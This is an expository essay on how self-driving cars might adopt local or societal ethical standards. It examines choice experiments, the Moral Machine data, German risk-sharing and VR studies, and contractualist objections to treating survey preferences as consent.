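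However, a car can use local custom to predict other drivers without adopting it. The algorithm of Schwarting and colleagues estimates other drivers' angles and chooses the car's own in separate steps. A car in Kampala could expect motorcycles to speed and leave more room for them, while keeping to the limit itself. At the junction with the painted island, even a car that stays off the markings has to expect the driver behind to cross them. Predictability is a much better reason to adopt a custom about who goes first than a custom of speeding, because a driver deciding whether to go first needs to know what the car will do.

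## Asking people what they would accept

Local custom shows how people drive now, but they may want something different from a self-driving car. The commuters in Raisaro's Kampala study would pay extra for a ride without speeding, although speeding is normal among the drivers there. A self-driving car could also do things that human drivers can't, such as keeping exactly the same distance from every cyclist, and there is no custom about those yet. Researchers therefore have to describe possible behaviour to people and ask what they would accept.

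A planner needs a measure of how people trade off safety against obeying the law. Asking them whether they care about each doesn't provide this, because most will say they care about both. In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose between described options that differ in several features, and researchers estimate the weight of each feature from the choices. The ethical goal function that Reed and colleagues propose needs weights of this kind.

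### From choices to weights

Suppose a survey describes each option by its levels of harm to a pedestrian and law-breaking by the car, both on a scale from 0 to 3. Under option A, the car strays briefly into a bus lane (law-breaking level 1) and seriously injures the pedestrian (harm level 2). Under option B, it swerves onto the wrong side of the road (law-breaking level 3) and the pedestrian has only a minor injury (harm level 1).

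An option's score, *V*, is the sum of its levels multiplied by their weights. With illustrative weights of −1.2 for harm and −0.5 for law-breaking, A scores −2.9 and B scores −2.7. Some people will still choose A, because they have different values, care about something the survey left out, or make a mistake. The logit model therefore turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(B) = exp(*V*<sub>B</sub>) / [exp(*V*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*V*<sub>B</sub>)]

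An option's chance of being chosen grows with the exponential of its score. B's score is 0.2 higher than A's, so people choose B 55% of the time.

Researchers use software to find the weights that make participants' choices most likely, much as inverse reinforcement learning infers weights from recorded driving. The main difference is that researchers decide which options people see in a survey.

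In a second town, people might give harm the same weight but law-breaking a weight of −0.8. A scores −3.2 and B scores −3.6, so only 40% choose B. People in the first town would accept up to 2.4 extra levels of law-breaking to avoid one level of harm (1.2 divided by 0.5), while people in the second would accept only 1.5. B involves two extra levels of law-breaking, so a car that followed the majority would choose B in the first town and A in the second.

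Researchers should compare these ratios between towns, because the weights also depend on how consistently people answer. In a third town with weights of −0.6 and −0.25, people make the same trade-off as in the first, but they answer less consistently and only 52% choose B. Someone who looked only at the weight on law-breaking might wrongly conclude that people there care less about the law.

Researchers should design the choice sets so that harm and law-breaking don't always rise together, because otherwise they can't separate the effects of the two. They should also avoid pairs in which one option is better in every respect, because those choices show only whether the participant was paying attention. Six features with four levels each give 4,096 options and about 8.4 million pairs, so researchers use software to pick a small number of pairs that make the estimates as precise as possible.

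### An ethical goal function from a Dutch campus

The most direct attempt to estimate such weights for self-driving cars uses a framework called Augmented Utilitarianism. Aliman and Kester (2019) introduced it for advanced AI in general in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*. They wanted to prevent "perverse instantiation", where a machine achieves its stated goal in a way that violates people's moral intuitions. Goodall's car, which saves money by hitting the helmeted motorcyclist, is an example. They propose basing the goal function on both outcomes and the context in which people make moral judgements.

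*Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2024) adapts the framework to driving. The adapted version combines consequences, duties and virtues with the perspective of the person who experiences the harm. The weights come from society, which makes the framework easy to adapt to different places but provides no independent check on whether those weights are defensible.

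In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) then estimated weights for six features. These were physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. Five had ranked highest in earlier experiments, and participants in those experiments had suggested the sixth.

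The researchers recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant faced 24 choice sets, drawn from a pool of 30. Each set described two possible actions by the car in a text table, and participants could also choose for the car to take no action. Both actions led to severe injury or death in 12 of the 30 sets, and to minor injury or none in the other 18. No set mixed the two levels of harm, because the researchers expected participants to avoid severe harm whatever the other features were.

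They fitted a separate logit model to each group, using 837 choices for severe harm and 1,251 for minor harm. This table shows how much some changes in an option would alter its score, calculated from their estimates:

| Change in the option | Severe harm | Minor harm |
|---|---|---|
| Victim dies instead of being severely injured | −1.15 | – |
| Victim has a minor injury instead of none | – | −1.12 |
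| Severe trauma instead of moderate distress | −0.55 | −1.46 |
| Victim was on a crossing instead of running out without looking | −1.89 | −0.49 |
| Victim is a child instead of over 80 | −1.30 | −0.32 |
| Car runs a red light or drives on the wrong side instead of obeying the law | −1.87 | −1.01 |
| Large-scale environmental damage instead of minimal damage | −0.60 | −0.66 |

Some of these figures are hard to believe. In the severe group, a serious breach of traffic law lowers the score more than a change from disability to death does. Suppose the car must either obey the law and kill someone or drive on the wrong side of the road and leave the same person severely injured. All else being equal, the model predicts that about 67% of participants would choose the lawful option. Yet every participant said physical harm should always count. Only 13% said the same of legality, and 21% said legality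 should never count.

The individual weights are probably imprecise. In the severe group, harming someone aged 20 to 49 lowers the score more than harming a child does, and briefly entering a bus lane lowers it more than speeding through a residential area. Gros and colleagues also found that many estimates were strongly correlated, so the data could not separate them well. They reduced each model to about 14 weights before testing its predictions.

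In their complete goal function, if one action leads to severe harm and the other doesn't, the car always takes the less harmful one, whatever the weights. The researchers based this rule on a pilot study with ten people, and the main experiment couldn't test it because no choice set mixed severe and non-severe outcomes. The rule is plausible when the outcomes are certain, but a planner deals with probabilities, so it would also need a rule for whether a tiny chance of severe injury outweighs a near-certain minor one.

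#### How good is 63.8%?

To test the simplified models, the researchers divided the choices into five parts, estimated the weights from four and used them to predict the choices in the fifth. They repeated this for each part. The predictions were right 63.8% of the time on average, ranging from 57.5% to 66.6% across the five parts.

Participants could choose either of two actions or neither, but the test left out the 3.4% of answers in which they chose neither, so the baseline for guessing is 50%. The sizes of the five parts suggest that the researchers split up individual choices instead of setting aside whole participants. If so, the models were trained on other people's answers to the same choice sets they were tested on, which makes prediction easier than in a new situation.

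Disagreement between participants limited how accurate any single formula could be. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees, was only 0.29. If participants chose the first and second actions about equally often overall, a formula that gives everyone the same answer could have matched their choices at most about 77% of the time. The models' accuracy was therefore roughly halfway between guessing and this maximum. That is respectable for a first attempt, but a car using these models would act against a typical participant's choice in more than a third of cases.

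Gros and colleagues accept that their results may not apply beyond similar groups of students. Four in five participants were aged 18 to 24, and only 8% travelled mainly by car. The researchers used text because it was the clearest way to present six features at once, but they acknowledge that it may not convey a traffic situation realistically. Some participants said they would have been more confident if they could have seen the situation. Gros and colleagues present the function as a first step, with the study to be repeated in other countries and the function revised through a feedback loop with the public.

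### How Germans would share out everyday risk

Choice experiments usually describe outcomes as certain, although most driving decisions only change the odds. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked 1,807 people in Germany to distribute a small risk of collision. The sample was representative by age, gender and federal state. Each participant saw one of 29 pictures of a self-driving car between two other road users, and moved the car left or right to one of 99 positions.

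The total chance of a collision was lowest with the car in the middle. Moving it to one side made a collision on that side more likely and one on the other side less likely. Participants were to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved.

Suppose an empty self-driving car drives between a car with five people on its left and a car with one person on its right, and that hitting either car would kill everyone in it. In the middle, the chance of hitting each car is one in a million, so a million such trips would cause an average of two collisions and six deaths. Further to the right, the chance might be 0.5 in a million for the car with five people and 2 in a million for the car with one, which would cause an average of 2.5 collisions but only 4.5 deaths. A car programmed only to avoid collisions would stay in the middle, while one programmed to minimise deaths would move to the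 right.

On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people. With one person on each side, they left it almost exactly in the middle. Each extra passenger on one side shifted it by about 2.2 positions, so a vehicle with five people got about 9 positions more room than a vehicle with one. This shift is modest, since there are about 49 positions between the middle and either edge.

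When participants imagined themselves riding in the self-driving car, they shifted it by 1.6 positions for each extra passenger, which was not significantly different from the shift when they did not imagine this. They were therefore willing to accept a higher risk to themselves to protect a larger group. Krügel and Uhl suspected that some participants had misunderstood, so they invited 108 of them back and asked where the passenger's risk was lowest. Of these, 92% correctly answered that it was in the middle.

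This result is more hopeful than Bonnefon's finding that people want to buy cars that protect their passengers. Accepting a slightly higher risk is much easier than accepting certain death, and it is closer to the choices a car makes in ordinary traffic. But participants gave up nothing by being generous. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with real money, which participants would lose whenever "their" car had a collision.

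The study is less informative about cyclists because every collision in it was fatal to everyone. Participants therefore had no reason to allow for the cyclist's greater vulnerability, which is a main reason for leaving more room on a real road. With one cyclist on the right and one person in the car on the left, they gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.088). As the number of people in that car rose, participants moved the self-driving car closer to the cyclist.

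### Choosing at the wheel

Virtual reality puts participants into the situation and gives them little time to think. In *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (2018), Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues tested 216 people in Germany and analysed the results of 189. Participants wore a headset and sat in a virtual car travelling at 36 km/h. When people appeared ahead, participants had four seconds to choose a lane. They could not brake, and the screen went black just before the collision.

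When one person stood in one lane and two, four or six in the other, participants hit the single person in 95.4% of trials. Their behaviour varied much more when saving others meant driving into a chasm. They sacrificed themselves in 52% of trials to save two people and in about 70% to save five or more. Across all group sizes, 39% of participants always sacrificed themselves and 20% never did. Another 17% sacrificed themselves only once the group was large enough, and the rest followed no consistent pattern.

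About 90% of participants saved a child instead of an adult or an elderly person, and 72% saved an adult instead of an elderly person. Participants also tended to save the more vulnerable person, with 62% saving a kneeling man, whose head was more exposed, instead of a standing one.

Bergmann and colleagues also tested whether people would drive onto the pavement and hit one person there to save a group in the road. With two people in the road, 85% drove onto the pavement, and with three or more, about 92% did. D'Amato and colleagues' rules and the German ethics commission's code both forbid this. The code also forbids any preference based on age. A car trained on these participants' choices would therefore break the commission's code in some of the cases where participants agreed most.

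The participants were 24 years old on average, and two-thirds were men. Bergmann and colleagues concede that a simulation doesn't trigger a real survival response, which matters most for the trials with the chasm. They add that trials with different numbers of people may have led participants to think they were supposed to do arithmetic.

### Why the answers may mislead

The missing brake may also have affected the result. A survey cited in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* found that people preferred a self-driving car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best outcome. More drivers in that survey wanted the car to swerve when the odds were unknown than when they were known. Someone who wants a car to brake in its lane could, without contradiction, swerve in a simulation that has no brake. The percentages from such studies apply only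 to the options participants had.

Even the way a survey presents the same story can change the answers. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, showed ordinary traffic scenes to 457 professional ethicists, about half of whom read a description while the others watched a video. In one scene, a parent is driving a child to school and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. The ethicists rated how acceptable the driver's behaviour was from 1 to 10:

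| Format | Driver follows the rule | Driver breaks the rule | Effect of a collision on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 3.79 | 5.17 | −1.97 |
| Video | 4.94 | 3.28 | −0.13 (not significant) |

People who read the scenarios rated drivers who broke the rule more favourably, but people who watched them rated those drivers less favourably. A goal function estimated from the readers' ratings would reward breaking the rule. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation. The drivers' characters were extreme (one was an abusive parent), which may have distracted people from the driving. All the drivers were also human. In a second study, 146 students watched similar scenes in a room with a 360-degree screen. They rated drivers who followed the rules about 0.9 points higher, and drivers who avoided a collision 0.7 to 0.8 points higher.

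The effect of a survey's format varies between studies, so researchers can't simply correct for it. The doctoral thesis *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, 2026) reports that immersive formats made people focus more on outcomes, but in the ethicists' ratings, outcomes mattered less on video. An earlier study cited by Cecchini and colleagues found no difference between text, video and virtual reality in life-and-death choices. A developer would need to repeat a survey in several formats and avoid relying on any weight whose sign changes between them.

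Leaving out a feature can make the weights useless for a particular decision. Only 19% of Gros and colleagues' participants were sure the six features covered everything, and several wanted to add harm to the car's occupants. The researchers had also dropped delay from their longer list, so a planner using these weights would never overtake a slow cyclist.

People may also answer the same question differently on another day, as some of Gros and colleagues' participants admitted. Participants switched between the first and second action in 56% of consecutive choices, which the researchers took as a sign of careful answering. But someone answering at random would switch about half the time, so this figure can't distinguish careful answers from careless ones. Repeating some questions a few weeks later would be a better test. If many people changed their answers, small differences between towns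 would be weak evidence that their ethical standards differ.

### Is a preference a form of consent?

Krügel and Uhl argue for treating survey answers as a kind of contract. Under contract theories of risk, imposing a risk on people is permissible only if they have agreed that it is acceptable. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a driving algorithm trained on the judgements of a representative sample could implement an "aggregate consensus". People give these judgements before any particular situation arises, when their immediate interests influence them less. A self-driving car could then follow principles that drivers endorse but forget when in a hurry.

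This resembles a veil of ignorance, but a thin one. Participants still know how old they are and whether they usually drive or cycle.

A contractualist would object that a preference isn't consent. People consent to what may happen to themselves, and they have to know the terms and be free to refuse. In these studies, participants mostly decided what should happen to strangers. Anyone who disagreed with the majority hasn't consented, and neither has anyone outside the sample.

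Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection does not require actual consent, but a majority preference is not enough to pass it. A 75-year-old might learn that cars will protect younger adults at her expense because 72% of participants did so in a simulator. She could object that she has as much right to use the road safely as anyone else. A younger adult might reply that he has more years to lose. A contractualist has to decide whose objection is stronger, regardless of how many participants protected the younger adult.

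Many of Gros and colleagues' participants had similar doubts. They considered the victim's age when choosing, but often described doing so as ethically problematic. The weights reflect their choices but not their doubts. A contractualist would want to know the reasons for both, which researchers can learn from interviews. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) used interviews with experts to develop a framework that puts safety first but permits limited departures from the law when strict compliance would undermine important values and there is a good justification. Experts can't speak for everyone on the road, though, so researchers would have to interview cyclists, pedestrians and passengers too.

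Contractualism is difficult to apply because somebody has to judge which objections are reasonable. Without evidence about what other people think, philosophers and engineers may mistake their own preferences for principles. Krügel and Uhl argue that even a society that adopts a principle from the top down should know whether it is imposing that principle on people who don't share it. Requiring everyone's actual consent would not solve the problem, because a single objector could then stop all traffic. A contractarian would give surveys a larger role, since people's preferences are evidence of which bargains they have reason to accept.

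Bergmann and colleagues take a middle position. They recommend Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. They deny that anyone can derive what a car ought to do from what people chose in an experiment, but under this method the clash over driving onto the pavement is still a reason to re-examine both the commission's rule and the participants' intuitions. The method doesn't determine which to revise, however, and people who start from different convictions may reach different results.

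Researchers could come closer to measuring consent if they asked people what they would accept as well as what they prefer. Suppose 60 out of 100 people prefer cars to pass cyclists at 1 metre, because it saves time, and the other 40 prefer 1.5 metres. When asked what they would accept, 35 say they could not accept 1 metre, but only five say they could not accept 1.5 metres. The narrower gap would win a survey of preferences, although far more people would accept the wider one. Researchers would still have to ask the objectors for their reasons, because a cyclist who is afraid of being hit has a stronger complaint than a driver who dislikes waiting.

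## How far standards differ between and within populations

If people in one town would accept a narrow passing distance and people in another would not, a self-driving car may need a different standard in each. But if residents within each town disagree strongly, many will still reject the standard set for their town. A developer therefore needs to know how much moral judgements differ both between and within places.

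### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. The groups have one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a pushchair, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat.

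Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve of them test six features, with two dilemmas for each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The remaining one is completely random. The software also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally.

Because the software assigned these features at random, the researchers could estimate the influence of each one separately. Their measure for age is

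effect = *P*(spared | younger) − *P*(spared | older),

averaged over all the other features. The worldwide figure was 0.49. Participants had to spare one group or the other, so the two probabilities add up to 1, and an effect of 0.49 means they spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, a split of 53% to 47%.

The size of an effect depends partly on which dilemmas the website offers. Age dilemmas always set a younger group against an older one. Awad and colleagues estimate that giving equal weight to dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would halve the effects of five features, including age. The figure of 0.49 therefore measures how much age matters when the groups differ in age, rather than across all crashes.

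The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. This table gives approximate ranges for the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, read from charts in the supplement:

| Preference | Effect, lowest to highest country | Share of decisions that followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65–85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
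| Younger over older | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.25 to 0.45 | 63–73% |
| Executives over homeless people | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60–75% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50–65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% |

Countries therefore differed mainly in how strong each preference was, and rarely in its direction. Some of the spread is also noise. If 100 people each judge two age dilemmas, the estimated effect has a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, which is more than half the range for age.

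### Western, Eastern and Southern clusters

To group the countries, Awad and colleagues converted each effect into a z-score, the number of standard deviations a country is above or below the average. They then repeatedly merged the most similar countries until three large clusters remained.

The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. Preferences for the young and for people of higher status were weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had stronger preferences for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The Western cluster had a stronger preference for staying on course.

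The clusters are compared in z-scores, which can make small differences look large. Suppose the standard deviation between countries is 0.05. A country one standard deviation below the worldwide effect of 0.49 has an effect of 0.44, and its participants still spare the younger group 72% of the time. Rankings can also exaggerate small differences. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* ranks Canada 29th, the United Kingdom 34th and South Africa 38th for sparing the young. If 130 countries are spread over a range of 0.2, neighbours in the ranking differ by less than 0.002 on average.

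The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for people crossing legally were about equally strong in all three clusters. These are among the preferences tested on the website that come closest to what a planner can use in ordinary traffic, because a car can distinguish its passengers from pedestrians and can often detect the signal's colour.

The names of the clusters are also only approximate. Kenya and South Africa, for example, belong to the Western cluster. When Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine clusters instead of three, Vietnam and Tunisia were grouped with the United States and the United Kingdom, and Brazil with Russia and Poland. They then paired each of the nine clusters with one of the nine cultural groups on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on surveys of values, and 54% of the countries matched. This is far better than chance, but a developer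 who chose a car's settings by cultural region would often be wrong.

### Correlations with institutions and inequality

Participants in countries where people have more confidence in laws and courts more strongly preferred to spare pedestrians who cross legally. This preference was 3.4 percentage points stronger for each standard deviation increase in the World Bank's rule-of-law index. Participants in countries with more unequal incomes favoured high-status characters more strongly. Those in individualistic cultures had stronger preferences for sparing larger groups, humans and the young, with rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.50.

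The experiment can show that changing a character's age changes people's choices, because the software assigned ages at random. Court quality was not randomized across countries, so its correlation with lower tolerance of jaywalking does not establish that better courts cause it. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weak institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment, but the correlation would also fit if these countries have fewer working signals and participants there picture someone who has no better way to cross.

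The link with inequality may come from who took part. Awad and colleagues point out that wealthier people are probably overrepresented among the participants, especially in unequal countries. The preference for executives over homeless people might therefore be that of a wealthy minority. People in unequal countries may also judge differently in general. *High economic inequality is linked to greater moralization* connects inequality with a greater tendency to see things in moral terms, based partly on 6,665 participants recruited at universities in 35 countries. That study wasn't about vehicles, and its evidence across countries is also correlational.

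Wealth, the rule of law and individualism tend to occur together. Awad and colleagues report that their main correlations hold when they control for several other variables, but they could control only for what they had measured. Neighbouring countries also often share a history, a religion or a legal system, so 130 countries provide much less evidence than 130 unrelated cases would.

Awad and colleagues treat the correlations as a sign that their data are reliable. People in countries culturally closer to the United States answered more like Americans, with a rank correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that the answers aren't random, but weaker evidence that they represent each country, because young men who enjoy online games might differ between countries in much the same way as everyone else does.

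### Who answered, and what they could answer

About 70% of the participants who gave their details were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reply that recruiting representative samples in so many countries would be nearly impossible, and that their participants resemble the people likely to adopt self-driving cars first. That might be enough for a manufacturer, but a social contract also has to cover people outside this group, such as older pedestrians who have never heard of the website.

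They also reweighted the American answers to match the census by age, gender, income and education. Most effects hardly changed, but the preference for pedestrians over passengers did. That matters because the division of risk between people inside and outside the car is central to any contract. Reweighting assumes that a 70-year-old who played the game thinks like one who didn't.

Rhim, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*, object to dilemmas of this type in general because they leave out regulations and responsibilities and invite people to decide who should die on the basis of personal features. Participants in the Moral Machine also knew exactly who each character was and that one group would certainly die, information that no vehicle has. A planner might estimate a 60% probability that a figure is a child, and someone who would swerve to save a child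 may not want the car to swerve on that estimate.

Awad and colleagues accept that this certainty is technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. They also argue that society should agree in advance on what cars should do in such dilemmas, however rare they are. This is a fair reply to people who dismiss the subject, but it doesn't make respondents' answers applicable to a car that must act on probabilities.

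#### The missing third option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) gave participants an option that the Moral Machine lacked: treating people equally regardless of age, gender or status. Large majorities chose it. Bigman and Gray concluded that the apparent preference for unequal treatment in the Moral Machine came from the design of its dilemmas.

The two results are compatible. Suppose 80 out of 100 people want a car to ignore age, 18 want it to favour the young and two want it to favour the old. On a website with only two buttons, the 80 still have to choose a group to spare. If 57 of them use youth as a tie-breaker and 23 spare the older group, the younger group is spared 75 times out of 100. The effect is 0.50, almost exactly what the Moral Machine found, even though 80 of the 100 people want the car to ignore age.

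In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues on the Moral Machine team objected that the wording "treat equally" sounds good, so people may choose it without thinking about what the car would do. They noted that when Bigman and Gray used a less positive wording in another study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also pointed to an unpublished part of their own project, in which participants used sliders to show how much each feature mattered to them and could therefore mark a feature as unimportant without using the word "equal".

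A survey with only two buttons can't detect people who reject the choice, but an attractive label such as "equal treatment" may draw in people who haven't considered the consequences. Equal treatment can mean several things. A car might stay in its lane whoever is there, choose at random, or save the larger group without considering who is in it. In ordinary traffic, it might give every cyclist the same 1.5 metres. A child who wobbles more than an adult would then bear more risk, so a car that equalised risk would have to give the child more room. A survey about equal treatment should therefore describe what the car does without using the word "equal".

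### One ranking in 42 countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) used the same website to study three older dilemmas about a runaway railway wagon that is about to kill five people. In "Switch", a man can divert the wagon onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In "Loop", the side track leads back to the five, and they survive only because the one person's body stops the wagon. In "Footbridge", the man has to push a large person off a bridge to stop the wagon.

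About 70,000 people answered all three dilemmas. On average across the countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries. The percentages varied between countries, particularly for Footbridge. The researchers attribute the common order to basic features of human thinking, since people everywhere seem to find it worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect, and worse still to use physical force. The variation between countries suggests that culture also affects these judgements.

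Countries could agree on a car's priorities but not on its thresholds. Two countries might both rank a cyclist's safety above a driver's convenience, but one would make the driver wait five seconds and the other a minute. Asking people only to rank their priorities would miss this difference.

The results also suggest that neither "East" nor "West" is a uniform group. Participants in the United States accepted sacrifice much more often than those in China or Japan, as earlier research had found. But the United States was among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least accepting Eastern ones, so studies that compare only these countries may exaggerate the difference between the regions. Rhim and colleagues' framework includes the proposition, which they offer for testing, that users from Eastern cultures will tend to judge each case by its context more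 than Western users do. The variation within Asia is a problem for this framework and a reason to test the proposition country by country.

Relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships, explained some of the variation. Fewer people accepted sacrifice where relational mobility was low. Its correlation with acceptance was 0.67 in Switch, 0.56 in Loop and 0.64 in Footbridge. Among Asian countries the correlation in Switch was 0.95, but the reported statistics imply that this figure is based on only six countries.

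According to the researchers, people who accept sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, and losing friends is worse where new ones are hard to find. The researchers recognise that this pressure might change what people think or only what they are willing to say. The difference matters for a local standard, because people who keep an opinion to themselves might still object to a car that goes against it.

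The sample was again skewed. Among the roughly 20,000 participants who gave demographic information, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32, and 73% had a college education. *Small-scale utilitarianism* provides one check on whether the results depend on this skew. It studied a horticultural population in Nicaragua and also found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five.

### Disagreement inside a country

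According to MIT News, the Moral Machine found no marked differences by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion, but larger differences between clusters of countries. The data don't support the conclusion that people within a country mostly agree.

If participants spare the younger group in 70% of decisions in one country and 80% in another, roughly the two ends of the range, a random decision from the first country will conflict with a random decision from the second 38% of the time (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8). Two random decisions will conflict 42% of the time within the first country and 32% within the second, an average of 37%. Knowing that two participants live in different countries therefore barely helps a developer predict whether they will disagree.

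Part of this conflict arises because the dilemmas differed in more than age and people sometimes answer inconsistently, not because people really disagree. But even Gros and colleagues' participants, mostly students on one campus, agreed little when they judged the same choice sets.

Demographic groups can have similar averages even when the people in each group disagree. Awad and colleagues compared the answers of 492,921 participants who gave personal details. No characteristic they measured reversed any preference, and none changed the probability of the majority choice by as much as 0.1. Men were less inclined than women to spare female characters. Religious participants were more inclined to spare humans over pets and less inclined to favour people who crossed legally.

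This last difference was 0.08 for each standard deviation of religiosity. The paper's text gives such figures as percentage points, but its model predicts a choice coded as 0 or 1, so 0.08 probably means 8 percentage points. If so, a typical difference in religiosity between two people predicts how they judge jaywalkers better than a typical difference in the rule of law between two countries does.

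The survey did not ask about migration background or how people usually travel. Awad and colleagues assigned participants to countries by their internet address, so someone who grew up in Jakarta and now lives in Hamburg counts as German. In the tipping and punctuality study by Krupka and colleagues, people at one American university could describe norms that varied with country of birth. Residents of one city may also have learned different rules about who gives way, and if a survey records only where they live now, the resulting differences in their answers would look like random variation.

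How people travel could matter even more, because it affects which risks they bear. People who drive every day and seldom walk have more reason to care about delays at crossings, while people who can't drive have more reason to care about the speed of approaching cars. To measure this, researchers could ask people how far they travel by each mode, then ask each person to judge the same manoeuvre both as a driver and as a pedestrian. If the answers changed with the role, the disagreement would depend partly on the role people happened to have, an influence that a veil of ignorance is meant to remove.

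Krügel and Uhl's experiment would be a better starting point for such comparisons than the Moral Machine because it used everyday risks and a representative German sample. Repeating it in other countries with the same pictures would show whether people there also give more room to a car with more people in it, and whether standards differ more between countries than between people in the same country.

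### The people at one crossing

A national average may not match the standards of the people who use a particular street. Suppose a national survey asks how fast a car should approach a crossing when someone is waiting. The 70% who mostly drive say 40 km/h, and the 30% who mostly walk say 20 km/h. The average is 34 km/h, which nobody chose. Outside a school where 80% of people are on foot, the average would be 24 km/h. Many of those on foot are children, whom the survey probably left out.

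As the number of issues grows, fewer people hold the majority view on all of them. For example, 75% of a population might take the majority view on each of five issues, such as speed, passing distance and how long a car should wait. If people's answers to the five questions are unrelated, only about 24% take the majority view on all five (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). A car that follows the majority on every issue would then fully satisfy less than a quarter of the population.

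A developer could respond by surveying smaller areas, but the estimates would quickly become unreliable. The margin of error for a percentage is about 3 points with 1,000 respondents nationwide, but about 22 points with 20 respondents at one crossing, so an apparent local custom could easily be chance. Statisticians can reduce this problem by pulling each small sample's estimate towards the average of similar places. For a school crossing, those would be other school crossings in the country, which probably resemble it more than a motorway junction in the same town does.

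The people at a crossing also change during the day. Commuters may pass through at eight in the morning, pensioners at eleven and people leaving bars at midnight. Surveying only residents would miss the commuters, while on a through road, surveying everyone who passes would give drivers the most weight. Choosing whom to count requires deciding who the parties to the contract are, which no statistical method can do.

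### Values, facts and readings of the question

Two people can give opposite answers to a survey and still have the same values. Suppose researchers ask two residents whether a car may pass a cyclist at 1 metre to save 10 seconds. One thinks the chance of injuring the cyclist is 1 in 100,000, and the other thinks it is 1 in a million. Both would accept a risk of up to 1 in 500,000 to save that time. The first says no and the second says yes, but they disagree only about how large the risk is, which good crash data could settle.

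A third resident also thinks the chance is 1 in a million but would accept only 1 in 5 million. She weighs safety against time differently, and no crash data will change that. A fourth answers a different question from the one the researcher meant. He says no because he imagined a lorry passing at 80 km/h, while the researcher had in mind a small car at 30 km/h.

Researchers can separate these sources by asking in stages. They first ask people whether the manoeuvre is acceptable, how risky they think it is, and what they pictured. They then show a video of the manoeuvre and ask again whether it is acceptable, and ask once more after giving the best available estimate of the risk. Suppose 60 out of 100 people object at the start, 50 still object after the video, and 30 still object after hearing the risk. Half of the original objections would then have come from a misunderstanding or a mistaken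 estimate. The remaining 30 people may have different values, though some may not believe the researchers' estimate.

The Moral Machine's scenarios specified who would die, to prevent disagreement about the facts, but participants may not have accepted these outcomes. Someone who spares the pedestrians instead of the passengers may be thinking that airbags could save the passengers, even though the website says they would die. Likewise, some people may doubt that one body could stop the railway wagon in Footbridge.

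Rhim and colleagues describe a case from earlier research that combines all three sources. A truck driver is about to collide head-on with a small car whose driver has carelessly changed lanes. If the truck driver brakes and turns, the other driver dies and he has a minor injury. If he leaves the road and hits a utility pole, he is seriously injured and no one else is hurt. Someone may choose the first option because they think careless drivers should bear the consequences, because they fear that hitting the pole would be fatal, or because they take the question to be what a frightened driver would do. Only the first reason is relevant to how to program a car.

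Factual differences between places can still justify different standards. If potholes make cyclists swerve more in one town than in another, passing at 1 metre is more dangerous there, and residents of both towns could agree that the car should leave more room. A planner that calculated risk from local data would do this without any change to its ethical weights. A developer who saw only that the two towns wanted different distances might instead give them different weights, and the car would then keep leaving extra room after the potholes had been repaired.

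## Choosing one standard where people disagree

Two residents may agree on how dangerous it is to pass a cyclist at 1 metre but disagree about whether the time saved is worth the danger. A self-driving car can't satisfy both, because it passes the cyclist only once, and the gap is the same for everyone involved.

People also need to know what a car will do. A pedestrian at a crossing can't tell which standard a car's owner or manufacturer prefers, so if half the cars stop for her and half drive on, she has to assume that none will stop. The standard can still vary by time and place, as long as only one applies in each place at any given time and people can tell which. For example, a town could use one standard outside a school in the morning and another on its ring road.

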